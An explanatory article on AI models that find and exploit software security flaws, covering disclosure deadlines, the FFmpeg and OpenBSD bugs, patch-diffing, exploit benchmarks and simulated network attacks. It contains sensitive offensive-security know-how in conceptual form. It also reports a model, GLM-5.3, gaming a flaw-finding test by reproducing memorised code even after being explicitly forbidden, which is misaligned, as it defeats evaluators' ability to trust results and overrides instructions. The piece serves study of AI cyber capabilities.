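# How AI that finds security flaws faster than people leads to scares, near misses and scrutiny of critical systems

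## What is a security flaw, and how were flaws found and fixed before AI?

Almost all software contains mistakes. Some are security flaws, which let an outsider do things the system's owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or crashing a server remotely. Much of computer security consists of finding and fixing these flaws before attackers use them. For decades this was slow work for a small number of specialists. In 2026 AI models began finding flaws in large numbers. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, and about 50 partner organisations used one model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The response to a discovery still depends on habits and institutions that developed when finding flaws was the hard part.

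### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its design that someone could use to make a system do what its owner forbids. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if it shows any customer's order to anyone who changes the order number in the page's address. A misspelt label on the same page is a mistake but not a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) apply much the same test, counting a weakness as a vulnerability if exploiting it would damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

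Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library, to protect their connections. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, the model used to find the ten thousand flaws, found a vulnerability in wolfSSL and built an exploit, a program or input that makes use of a vulnerability. Anthropic explained that the exploit would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents used to verify a website's identity, and put up a fake bank site that looked genuine. Until wolfSSL's makers learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about and for which no fix exists. The makers then issued a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Once the flaw was public, it became an N-day, a known vulnerability that attackers can still exploit on devices without the patch.

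Some sources use "zero-day" more narrowly. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news article about counts by Google's threat researchers, defines it as a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker knows of it. A count of such flaws leaves out every flaw that a friendly researcher found first, so figures from different sources may not be comparable.

The wolfSSL flaw is numbered CVE-2026-5194. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public system that numbers known vulnerabilities so that a manufacturer and a hospital can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of them software makers, assign the numbers and publish a short record for each. The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026).

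Nobody can treat that many flaws as equally urgent, so most also get a severity rating, usually low, medium, high or critical. A flaw that gives a stranger full control of a server over the internet, without a password, would normally rate critical. One that lets a user crash a program on their own laptop would rate far lower. The rating estimates potential harm and doesn't predict whether a flaw will be attacked. Silvanovich (2026), writing in *Policy and Disclosure* for Project Zero, Google's team that hunts for unknown flaws, says severity affects what happens to users but not whether attackers will find the flaw.

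### The life of a flaw

In 1998 the programmers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, added a feature that lets one computer tell another exactly which pieces of a transmission have arrived. They left out a check, so an attacker could crash an OpenBSD machine from across the network. Nobody reported the flaw for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found it.

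When Anthropic finds a flaw, it first tells the program's maintainers in private. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program and accept changes to it. They must then triage the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and deciding which flaws to fix first. The OpenBSD maintainers had released a patch by 7 April 2026, when Carlini and colleagues published the details.

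That patch did not protect machines whose owners had not installed it. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, insists that a flaw is fixed for the end user only when the update is on the device. Often the patch must first go through another company. For example, a chip maker may repair its driver, but a phone maker must then build the repair into its own update before customers can download it. Willis calls the delay between the chip maker's repair and the phone maker's update the "upstream patch gap" and found that it made flaws in chips and their drivers last considerably longer.

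An attack can come at any point on this path. Someone could have found the OpenBSD flaw in 2005 and kept it secret. Someone could also find it independently after it has been privately reported but before the maintainer fixes it. Project Zero (2019) had growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws that defenders report. Or an attacker could wait for the patch and learn of the flaw from it.

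Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. The changed lines show where the flaw was and usually what kind it was. With open-source software, attackers can simply read the changes; with closed software, they have to compare the finished programs, which is harder. Project Zero therefore regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to a public disclosure, even when the maintainers do not label it as a security fix. Any patch that protects users who update promptly also gives attackers information they can use against users who do not.

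### The exposure window

For any one machine, the risk comes down to two dates:

exposure window = date the patch is on the machine − date attackers can first use the flaw

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on day 0 and the maker releases a patch on day 47. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* uses this case to illustrate the rules that Google's team followed until November 2026, under which the technical details become public on day 77. A hospital installs the patch on day 95. If attackers needed the published details and could use them at once, the hospital's window is 95 − 77 = 18 days. If they worked out the flaw from the patch on the day it was released, the window is 95 − 47 = 48 days. If they had found the flaw themselves on day 10, the window is 95 − 10 = 85 days. A clinic that installed the patch on day 48 has a window of zero, one or 38 days in the same three situations.

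Silvanovich argues that language models have sped up the study of patches so much that it is now reasonable, though imperfect, to assume zero days between a patch and an exploit. That makes 48 days the realistic figure for the hospital's exposure, or more if an attacker found the flaw before the patch was released.

A near miss is an event that could have caused great harm but caused much less, or none. One example is a flaw that would have let strangers take over thousands of hospital servers, but that the hospitals patched before any attacker tried to use it. When an attacker does get in, or when the only safe course is to switch the vulnerable system off, the organisation needs operational resilience, which is the ability to keep essential services running through a disruption or restore them in time. A bank has it if customers can still pay by card while engineers take a vulnerable system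 offline for a day.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Researchers who find a new flaw usually tell the software's maintainers privately, and the public only after an agreed time. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is a compromise. Publishing at once would reveal the flaw to attackers, but maintainers may never fix a flaw that is only reported to them privately.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let each software maker decide when the public should learn of a flaw. According to Google's Project Zero team, many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team then adopted a fixed deadline of 90 days. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under this rule, and the details had come out before users could get a patch in only 95 cases, a success rate of 95.5%. That rate probably overstates how well deadlines work in general, because a report from Google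 is hard to ignore. Project Zero concedes that some makers put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline.

The deadline also drew criticism. In 2015 Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product before Microsoft could patch it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Project Zero had an answer to the obvious complaint that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. It argued that a typical report covers one link in a chain of flaws that an attacker would need, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find a substitute for that link anyway. This assumes that turning a report into an attack takes a lot of work, which was a good assumption in 2019 but is a much weaker one now.

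According to Anthropic, the common convention by 2026 was to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a patch came sooner, about 45 days after the patch. In practice, finders count the 90 days from when they report the flaw. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it. Project Zero waited 30 days after a patch, as did the security firm Trail of Bits under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

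In November 2026, two of the best-known finders of security flaws changed their disclosure terms within four days of each other. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company no longer believes the two assumptions behind the old 90-day disclosure period, which were that fixes move at human speed and that a second party is unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

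| Finder | In force | Details public after the report | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | until 12 November 2026 | 90 days, if no patch | 30 days |
| Project Zero | from 13 November 2026 | 90 days, patched or not | no separate wait |
| Project Zero | from 2 February 2027 | 60 days, patched or not | no separate wait |
| Project Zero | from 3 January 2028 | 30 days, patched or not | no separate wait |
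| Anthropic | reports before 1 January 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic | reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 30 days |

Project Zero's first step is gentler than it looks. If a maker patches on day 47, the details are now published on day 90 instead of day 77. A maker that patches on day 83 loses time, because publication used to come on day 113. The main tightening starts in February. Silvanovich says the schedule is gradual because software makers told her team that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some makers would give up on a deadline they could not meet.

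Both organisations shorten the deadline to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress. Some repairs cannot be hurried, so Google gave the makers of computer processors 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the processors' design. In November Anthropic admitted that it was keeping serious flaws private past its own 90-day limit, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Many of those maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

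### A list of flaws that attackers have used

Most vulnerabilities are never used in a known attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw: it must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and owners must have a clear way to address it, such as installing an update.

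The second condition is that a flaw has been exploited, not just that it is exploitable. A failed attack counts, and so does one against a honeypot, a decoy system set up to record attempted attacks. Being easy to attack is not enough, and neither is having demonstration code published by a researcher. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counted 1,814 flaws in the catalogue in early December 2026. That total covers everything since 2021, while 2026 alone brought more than 100,000 new CVE numbers. The true number of exploited flaws must be higher, because CISA has no evidence of attacks that nobody notices.

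CISA created the catalogue alongside an order that set deadlines for federal agencies to patch the flaws in it, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Since June 2026, whether a flaw is in the catalogue has been one of four factors that determine how quickly an agency must act. The other three are whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give them (CISA, 2026).

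### How people looked for flaws, and what they missed

Three of the four main ways to find a vulnerability before AI were expert code review, penetration testing and bug bounties. In expert code review, a specialist reads the source code for mistakes. A good reviewer understands what the code is for and can notice a flaw that causes no visible trouble, but reading is slow and large programs run to millions of lines. In penetration testing, an organisation hires people to break into its systems within agreed limits. The testers need only one way in and stop when the contract ends, so they have little reason to examine the old code beneath those systems. Many companies also offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Outsiders therefore look mostly at the products of companies that pay.

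Fuzzing is the automated method of finding flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Better fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and generate variations of it. Fuzzing has found a great many flaws, and it can run continuously without any understanding of the code.

Fuzzing still missed some flaws. Nearly every major video service relies on a library called FFmpeg, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz libraries like it. Carlini and colleagues report a flaw in FFmpeg that began with a mistake in 2003 and became dangerous in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices, but one of the numbers also means "no slice here". Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, so they never use that number for a real slice. A frame with an extremely large number of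 slices does, which makes the program write data outside the memory reserved for it and crash. Random changes to a video file will practically never produce such a frame, which is probably why fuzzers missed the flaw.

The OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for another reason. It combines two mistakes, one harmless by itself and the other unreachable without the first, so a reviewer who noticed either could reasonably have dismissed it. Other flaws cause no crash, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes misses them. For example, a library that accepts a forged certificate keeps running normally.

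Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the FFmpeg flaw. Strictly speaking, nobody reported it. No public evidence can show whether someone found this flaw, or any other old one, and kept it secret.

### The earlier scare over fuzzing

All of these methods are dual-use, meaning they can help people repair a program or attack it. Fuzzing caused the most worry because it was cheap and automatic. Carlini and colleagues recall that when people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some feared attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. But defenders adopted them too. Fuzzers such as AFL became standard tools, and the OSS-Fuzz project now puts large resources into testing important open-source programs so that maintainers can fix flaws that attackers might otherwise find first.

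Carlini and colleagues expect AI to eventually go the same way as fuzzers, after a transition that may be rough. But they cover the history in a few sentences, without figures, and they work for a company that sells the new tool. The two cases also differ in how much skill an attacker needs. Fuzzers produced crashes, but a skilled person then had to work out whether a crash could be exploited and build the exploit by hand, which must have held back many attackers who could run a fuzzer. In Anthropic's tests, engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a way into a program in the evening and had a working exploit by morning.

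## How does an AI model find a flaw that people missed?

Carlini and colleagues published the method behind the OpenBSD and FFmpeg findings in April 2026. It is simple and mostly matches how people look for flaws: read the code, suspect a problem and test it. Claude Mythos Preview does this as an agent, meaning an AI model that works in a loop towards a goal and uses tools such as a code editor or a debugger. Many copies can work at once, so a search can cover every important file in a program, including old ones that everybody assumes somebody else has checked.

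### From a one-paragraph request to a report

A researcher first sets up a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer. It holds the program and its source code and has no internet access. The researcher then starts Mythos Preview in the container through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gives it one paragraph of instructions, essentially to find a security vulnerability in the program.

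If a thousand agents started from that request alone, many would find the same flaw. So the researchers have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5, because outsiders can reach any mistake in it. The researchers then give each agent a different file to focus on, starting with the highest-rated files.

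The agent reads the code and makes a guess, for example that nothing checks the length of an incoming message. It then runs the program to test the guess. If the result is unclear, it can add lines that print what the program is doing, or pause the program in a debugger, before it revises the guess or tries another. At the end of a run, the agent either concludes that there is no flaw or writes a report with an input that demonstrates the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.

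A final agent judges whether each reported flaw is real and interesting. This removes real but trivial flaws, such as one that affects one user in a million under odd circumstances. Human specialists check the most serious reports before anyone tells the maintainers. When a maker keeps its source code secret, the model first reconstructs likely source code from the finished program, and the agents check their guesses against the original program.

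Filtering comes last, but it is important because models can report flaws that aren't there. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight cheap models on another flaw that Anthropic had found, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. Given the faulty function and some context, all eight recognised the flaw. Fort later gave six models the repaired function, three times each. Only one model recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar searched about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that anyone can download. The search found the flaw, but there were so many false reports that it was hard to pick out.

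Fort, whose company runs a rival flaw-finding system, concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because Fort had already picked out the one relevant function, while Mythos Preview had to find it among hundreds of files.

### What a crash can confirm

Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors, partly because a machine can confirm them. Programs written in languages such as C manage their own memory. If a program reserves room for 100 numbers and then writes a 101st, it overwrites whatever is stored next to them, often with no visible effect. AddressSanitizer, a standard testing tool, stops a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. An agent that reports a memory error can therefore supply an input that makes AddressSanitizer stop the program, which it can't do if the error isn't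 real. Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false reports in their FFmpeg work.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls a tool of this kind a "task verifier". The verifier also helps during the search, because it shows at once whether an attempt has worked, so the agent can keep adjusting until one does.

The alarm shows that an error is real, but not that it matters for security. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, went through nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to the browser's maker, Mozilla. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 were true positives, while Ben Asher and colleagues count only 22 vulnerabilities. Both numbers can be right because Mozilla had asked for every crash, including those that Anthropic's researchers had not checked for security consequences.

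The alarm also doesn't show how serious a flaw is. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a subtitle-handling flaw that crashed FFmpeg the same way in all three runs. Mythos Preview rated it critical, and an outside security firm rated it medium. But in an early sample of 198 reports, human reviewers chose exactly the same rating as the model 89% of the time.

Flaws of logic or permission don't set off a comparable alarm. When an online shop's software shows customers' orders to strangers, it runs exactly as written and never touches the wrong memory. Recognising the flaw requires knowing that customers should see only their own orders, a rule the programmers may never have written down.

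According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. For example, it found ways to log in without a password and ways for strangers to make themselves administrators. But the researchers concede that their near-perfect check for other flaws doesn't work on these, so someone has to read and judge each report. In April, outsiders could not judge the login flaws because the software makers had not yet patched them and Anthropic withheld the details.

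### The FFmpeg flaw: one number with two meanings

The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg is a small memory error in the code that decodes H.264, a very common video format. The decoder divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. To smooth the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table that records the slice number for every block position.

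Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding, the program fills the whole table with 65,535, which stands for "no owner". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit, so it can also reach 65,535.

A block at the left edge of the picture has no neighbour on its left, so the entry for that position still holds 65,535. If the block belongs to slice 7, the program compares 7 with 65,535 and ignores the missing neighbour because the numbers differ. The same happens in every slice up to 65,534. In slice 65,535 the numbers match, so the program treats the missing neighbour as a real block of the same slice, writes outside the memory reserved for it and crashes.

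Slice numbers start at 0, so a frame needs 65,536 slices before this can happen. In a well-formed video, each slice contains at least one block, so a full-HD frame, which has 8,160 blocks, can have at most 8,160 slices.

A fuzzer was unlikely to produce such a frame by chance. Keeping the inputs that reach new code did not help, because ordinary videos already reach this part of the program. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a figure from Anthropic that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The crash depends on the counter's value when the program reaches that line, and a typical fuzzer does not treat a rise from 7 to 8 as progress.

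Past reviewers may have missed the flaw because each piece of the code looks reasonable on its own. C programmers commonly fill tables this way, and 16 bits are enough for the slices of any real video. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have had to consider how the table, the marker and the counter interact when the code reads a video that no camera produces.

The FFmpeg flaw would have let an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Its discovery is good evidence that the model can find flaws that years of testing missed, though it does little to suggest that FFmpeg's users were in great danger during those years.

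Other people soon found the same flaw with other tools. One of them, tosanjay, used a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a budget of under $12 and worked from the compiled program without its source code. But tosanjay already knew what the flaw was, pointed the model at the H.264 code and refined the tool's rules after a first attempt failed to link the parts of the flaw. The second attempt still produced only a plausible suspicion, with no crash to confirm it. Finding a known flaw again is much easier and cheaper than finding it the first time.

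### The OpenBSD flaw and the "$50 run"

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD took more reasoning to find. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that the receiver has reported as arrived. It lacked a check on the start of a reported range, and it mishandled reports that removed the only gap on the list and added a new one at the same time. It then tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed.

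Such a report is possible even though its range must start both before the old gap and after the newest data received, which lies beyond that gap. The numbers in this protocol wrap round like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by going the shorter way round. If the gap is at 12 o'clock and the newest data is at 1 o'clock, half past six counts as before 12, because it is five and a half hours back, and as after 1, because it is five and a half hours on. A check on the start of the range would have rejected a number so far from the others.

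An attacker could have used this flaw to crash machines repeatedly but not to take them over. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, thinks such an attack has probably never happened.

Anthropic searched OpenBSD in about 1,000 runs, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found this flaw, which had survived for 27 years, cost under $50. That figure understates the cost of finding the flaw because it excludes the other runs, and Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Spending only $50 would almost certainly have turned up something less serious or nothing.

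The $20,000 figure overstates the cost of finding this one flaw, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings in all, the average cost was about $500, although this flaw was the most serious. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. These sums appear to cover only the use of the model, not the specialists who check its reports. Still, a company or a criminal group could easily afford a search at this price, and so could some open-source projects.

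### Working back from a patch

A published patch gives an agent a much better starting point than a request to find a vulnerability somewhere, because the changed lines point to the flaw. If the programmers added a check, the agent can look for an input that the check would stop. It then tries that input on both the old and patched versions. If only the old version crashes, the agent has found the flaw that the patch fixed.

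A vague label on the patch doesn't prevent this. OpenBSD released its three-line repair as a "reliability fix" on 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. OpenBSD (2026) disclosed in the notice that certain invalid network packets "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system, and anybody could read the changed lines of code below the notice.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) timed Mythos Preview on 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model received the changed lines, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and the unpatched and patched versions of the software, but had no internet access. For 14 of the 18 patches, it produced an input that crashed only the unpatched version. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took no more than 40.

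Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The researchers gave the model the compiled programs from before and after each patch, a machine reconstruction of the old code, and Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. An exploit takes more than a crash, and the model built working exploits for fewer than half the patches in either test.

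People used to need much longer to exploit a known flaw. Xiao and colleagues write that WannaCry, a malicious program, spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The security firm Mandiant found in a 2020 analysis that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws.

The faster attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, the less time owners have to update safely. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox typically sat in its public source code for 19 days before the release that contained them, so attackers could start studying them before users had anything to install. An attacker who needs a month to work out the flaw would be too late to harm a user who updates on release day. But Mythos Preview had its first working exploit in just under an hour. Against an attacker that fast, the same user would be exposed for almost 19 days before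 an update was available.

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack in two respects. The model was told that each patch fixed a security flaw and how serious Mozilla thought the flaw was, whereas an attacker watching Mozilla's public code would first have to pick out the security fixes from the other changes. An attack on the full browser would also have to get past defences that the test left out.

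### From Big Sleep to general models

Google's first success with an AI agent of this kind, in 2024, also started from code changes. Google Project Zero (2024) and Google DeepMind gave Big Sleep, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program. They asked it to look for related problems that the changes had left unfixed. The team thought the models of the time would do better with a concrete lead than with an open-ended search.

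Big Sleep's first test failed because it relied on an extension that its copy of SQLite lacked. The agent switched to a built-in feature, wrote a new test and crashed the program, although the flaw was slightly different from the one it had been looking for. The cause resembled the later FFmpeg case. A field that normally held a column number could also hold −1 as a special marker, and one function did not allow for that. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it appeared in any official release.

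The Google team then failed to find the same flaw with a fuzzer in 150 hours of processor time. They gave this result little weight because the fuzzer was poorly suited to SQLite's text commands, and one of the project's regular fuzzing set-ups had left out the feature that contained the flaw. They thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw before attackers could exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025).

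The next month, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 of these and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

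All seven systems used fuzzers, and in most of them the fuzzer and the language model helped each other. The model wrote inputs to get the fuzzer into code it could not reach, and the fuzzer could vary even the inputs that failed. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran an ordinary fuzzer alone under ideal conditions. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of 40 in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. The models had much more to add in Java, where programs often need inputs with a more elaborate structure.

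DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as correctly judging someone else's bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total cost as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws found, though seven teams were duplicating much of each other's work.

By early 2026, a general model could find flaws with less specialized setup than before. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software without special tools or elaborate instructions, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The flaws ranged from ones that could crash a program to ones that could corrupt its memory, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Mythos Preview followed two months later.

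Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting flaws to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and write that Anthropic did not specifically train it for this. Outsiders cannot inspect the training, but the explanation is plausible. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026), thinks finding flaws may be the software task best suited to language models. Flaws follow patterns, the public record is full of examples, and an agent can test each guess and learn from the result. If Anthropic's explanation is right, any company that builds a model that is better at programming will probably also make it better at finding flaws, even without trying to.

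## How good are the models, and how widely has the ability spread?

To attack a program through an unknown flaw, somebody has to find the flaw and then build an exploit for it. A model can be much better at one than the other. Most public tests measure exploit building, which a computer can score by checking whether the attack worked. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found no test of discovery in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The evidence is therefore much firmer for exploits than for discovery.

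### From a crash to control

In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The 181 figure counts successful attempts, and some must have exploited the same flaw, because Opus 4.6's whole search of Firefox had led to only 112 reports.

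The target was also easier to attack than a real browser because Anthropic had removed some protections, most importantly the sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic called Opus 4.6's exploits crude and acknowledged that Firefox's full defences would have been effective against them. Mythos Preview escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's at least once, with an exploit that combined four flaws, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the model would manage it.

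In another of Anthropic's tests, the models had to find the flaws themselves. The researchers picked about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Each model got one run at each entry point, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

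Ten takeovers in 7,000 runs is a rate of one in 700. That may still be enough for an attacker who cares about one program, because they can run the model on it hundreds of times, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD.

Anthropic designed both of these tests and ran them on its own models. In May 2026, two academic benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) gave outsiders a better view of what the models could do. *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Software then checks for 16 abilities, ending with arbitrary code execution (running any commands the attacker chooses inside V8). V8's sandbox stays on. The checks also rearrange the program's memory between replays, so an exploit fails if it worked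 only because it happened to use the right memory address.

Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution with 21 of the 41, counting a flaw if any of six trials succeeded. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one succeeded with two flaws when run inside a proprietary agent program.

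ExploitGym is a broader test, built by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions from 898 patched flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and many other open-source programs. The model receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, then has two hours to break into a running copy of the program and retrieve a secret text. In the standard version, the researchers switch off some of the usual protections.

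Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw on 157 tasks, or 17% of the total. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow such an attack, so the model solved roughly a quarter of the solvable tasks. It also fetched the secret on 69 other tasks through flaws other than the intended one. Those count as failures on the benchmark, though they would be just as useful to a real attacker.

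| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine, several hundred attempts | working exploit | 2 | 181 |
| About 7,000 entry points, one run each | complete control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | arbitrary code execution in any of six trials | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | break-in through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |

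### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine. To steal a company's data, the attacker may then have to find passwords, move to other machines and work out which ones hold valuable data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can do this on simulated networks. It gives an agent a goal, and the agent has to find and carry out every step of the attack.

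According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model did significantly better on these simulations than earlier models. In May Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's networks. It completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

AISI chose vulnerable networks and, as the journalist Quinn reported, couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The agent also starts with a foothold and a goal, whereas a real attacker must first find a way in, often without knowing what software the target runs. The target's staff may also notice the attack and cut the connection. A simulation in which nobody reacts probably overstates how often an attack would succeed, and nobody has a good estimate of by how much.

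The company Irregular tests AI models for security risks using simulated attacks based on real incidents. Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs, and its successor Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June, completed 37%.

When Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is rough, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some people had argued in the spring that the two models were about equally good, but Epoch AI found that some comparisons had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others had used tests on which both models were close to the top score.

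### Remembered answers and selected results

Both academic benchmarks use patched flaws, which are public. A model's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even a published exploit. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the model retains what it learned in training.

Irregular found that models' memory of existing code is a serious problem in tests of how well they find flaws. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by noticing what changed, without understanding why the flaw is dangerous. In some runs, though, the remembered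 code only supported a conclusion that the model had already reached. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even after Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too.

Memorized answers can't explain all of the models' results. Nobody had reported the OpenBSD flaw, so Mythos Preview could not have learned about it in training. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 thefts became public after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a total of $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million.

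One ExploitBench result is also hard to explain by memorization. The publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed a more reliable approach with the person who wrote one of them, but they dropped it as too complex. Mythos Preview implemented that approach, and Lee knew of no public information about it.

Developers also choose which results to publish. In Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, a sceptic complains that outsiders can't try the model and don't know how much people helped it. The complaint was fair in April, when maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Anthropic had found and the company was keeping the rest secret. Anthropic did publish digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports, so when it releases one of them, anyone can confirm that the company had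 it in April. But the fingerprints don't show how many searches failed for each one that succeeded.

Academic benchmarks give a partial answer, because their tasks are fixed in advance and every failure counts. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but it handed over the full records, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

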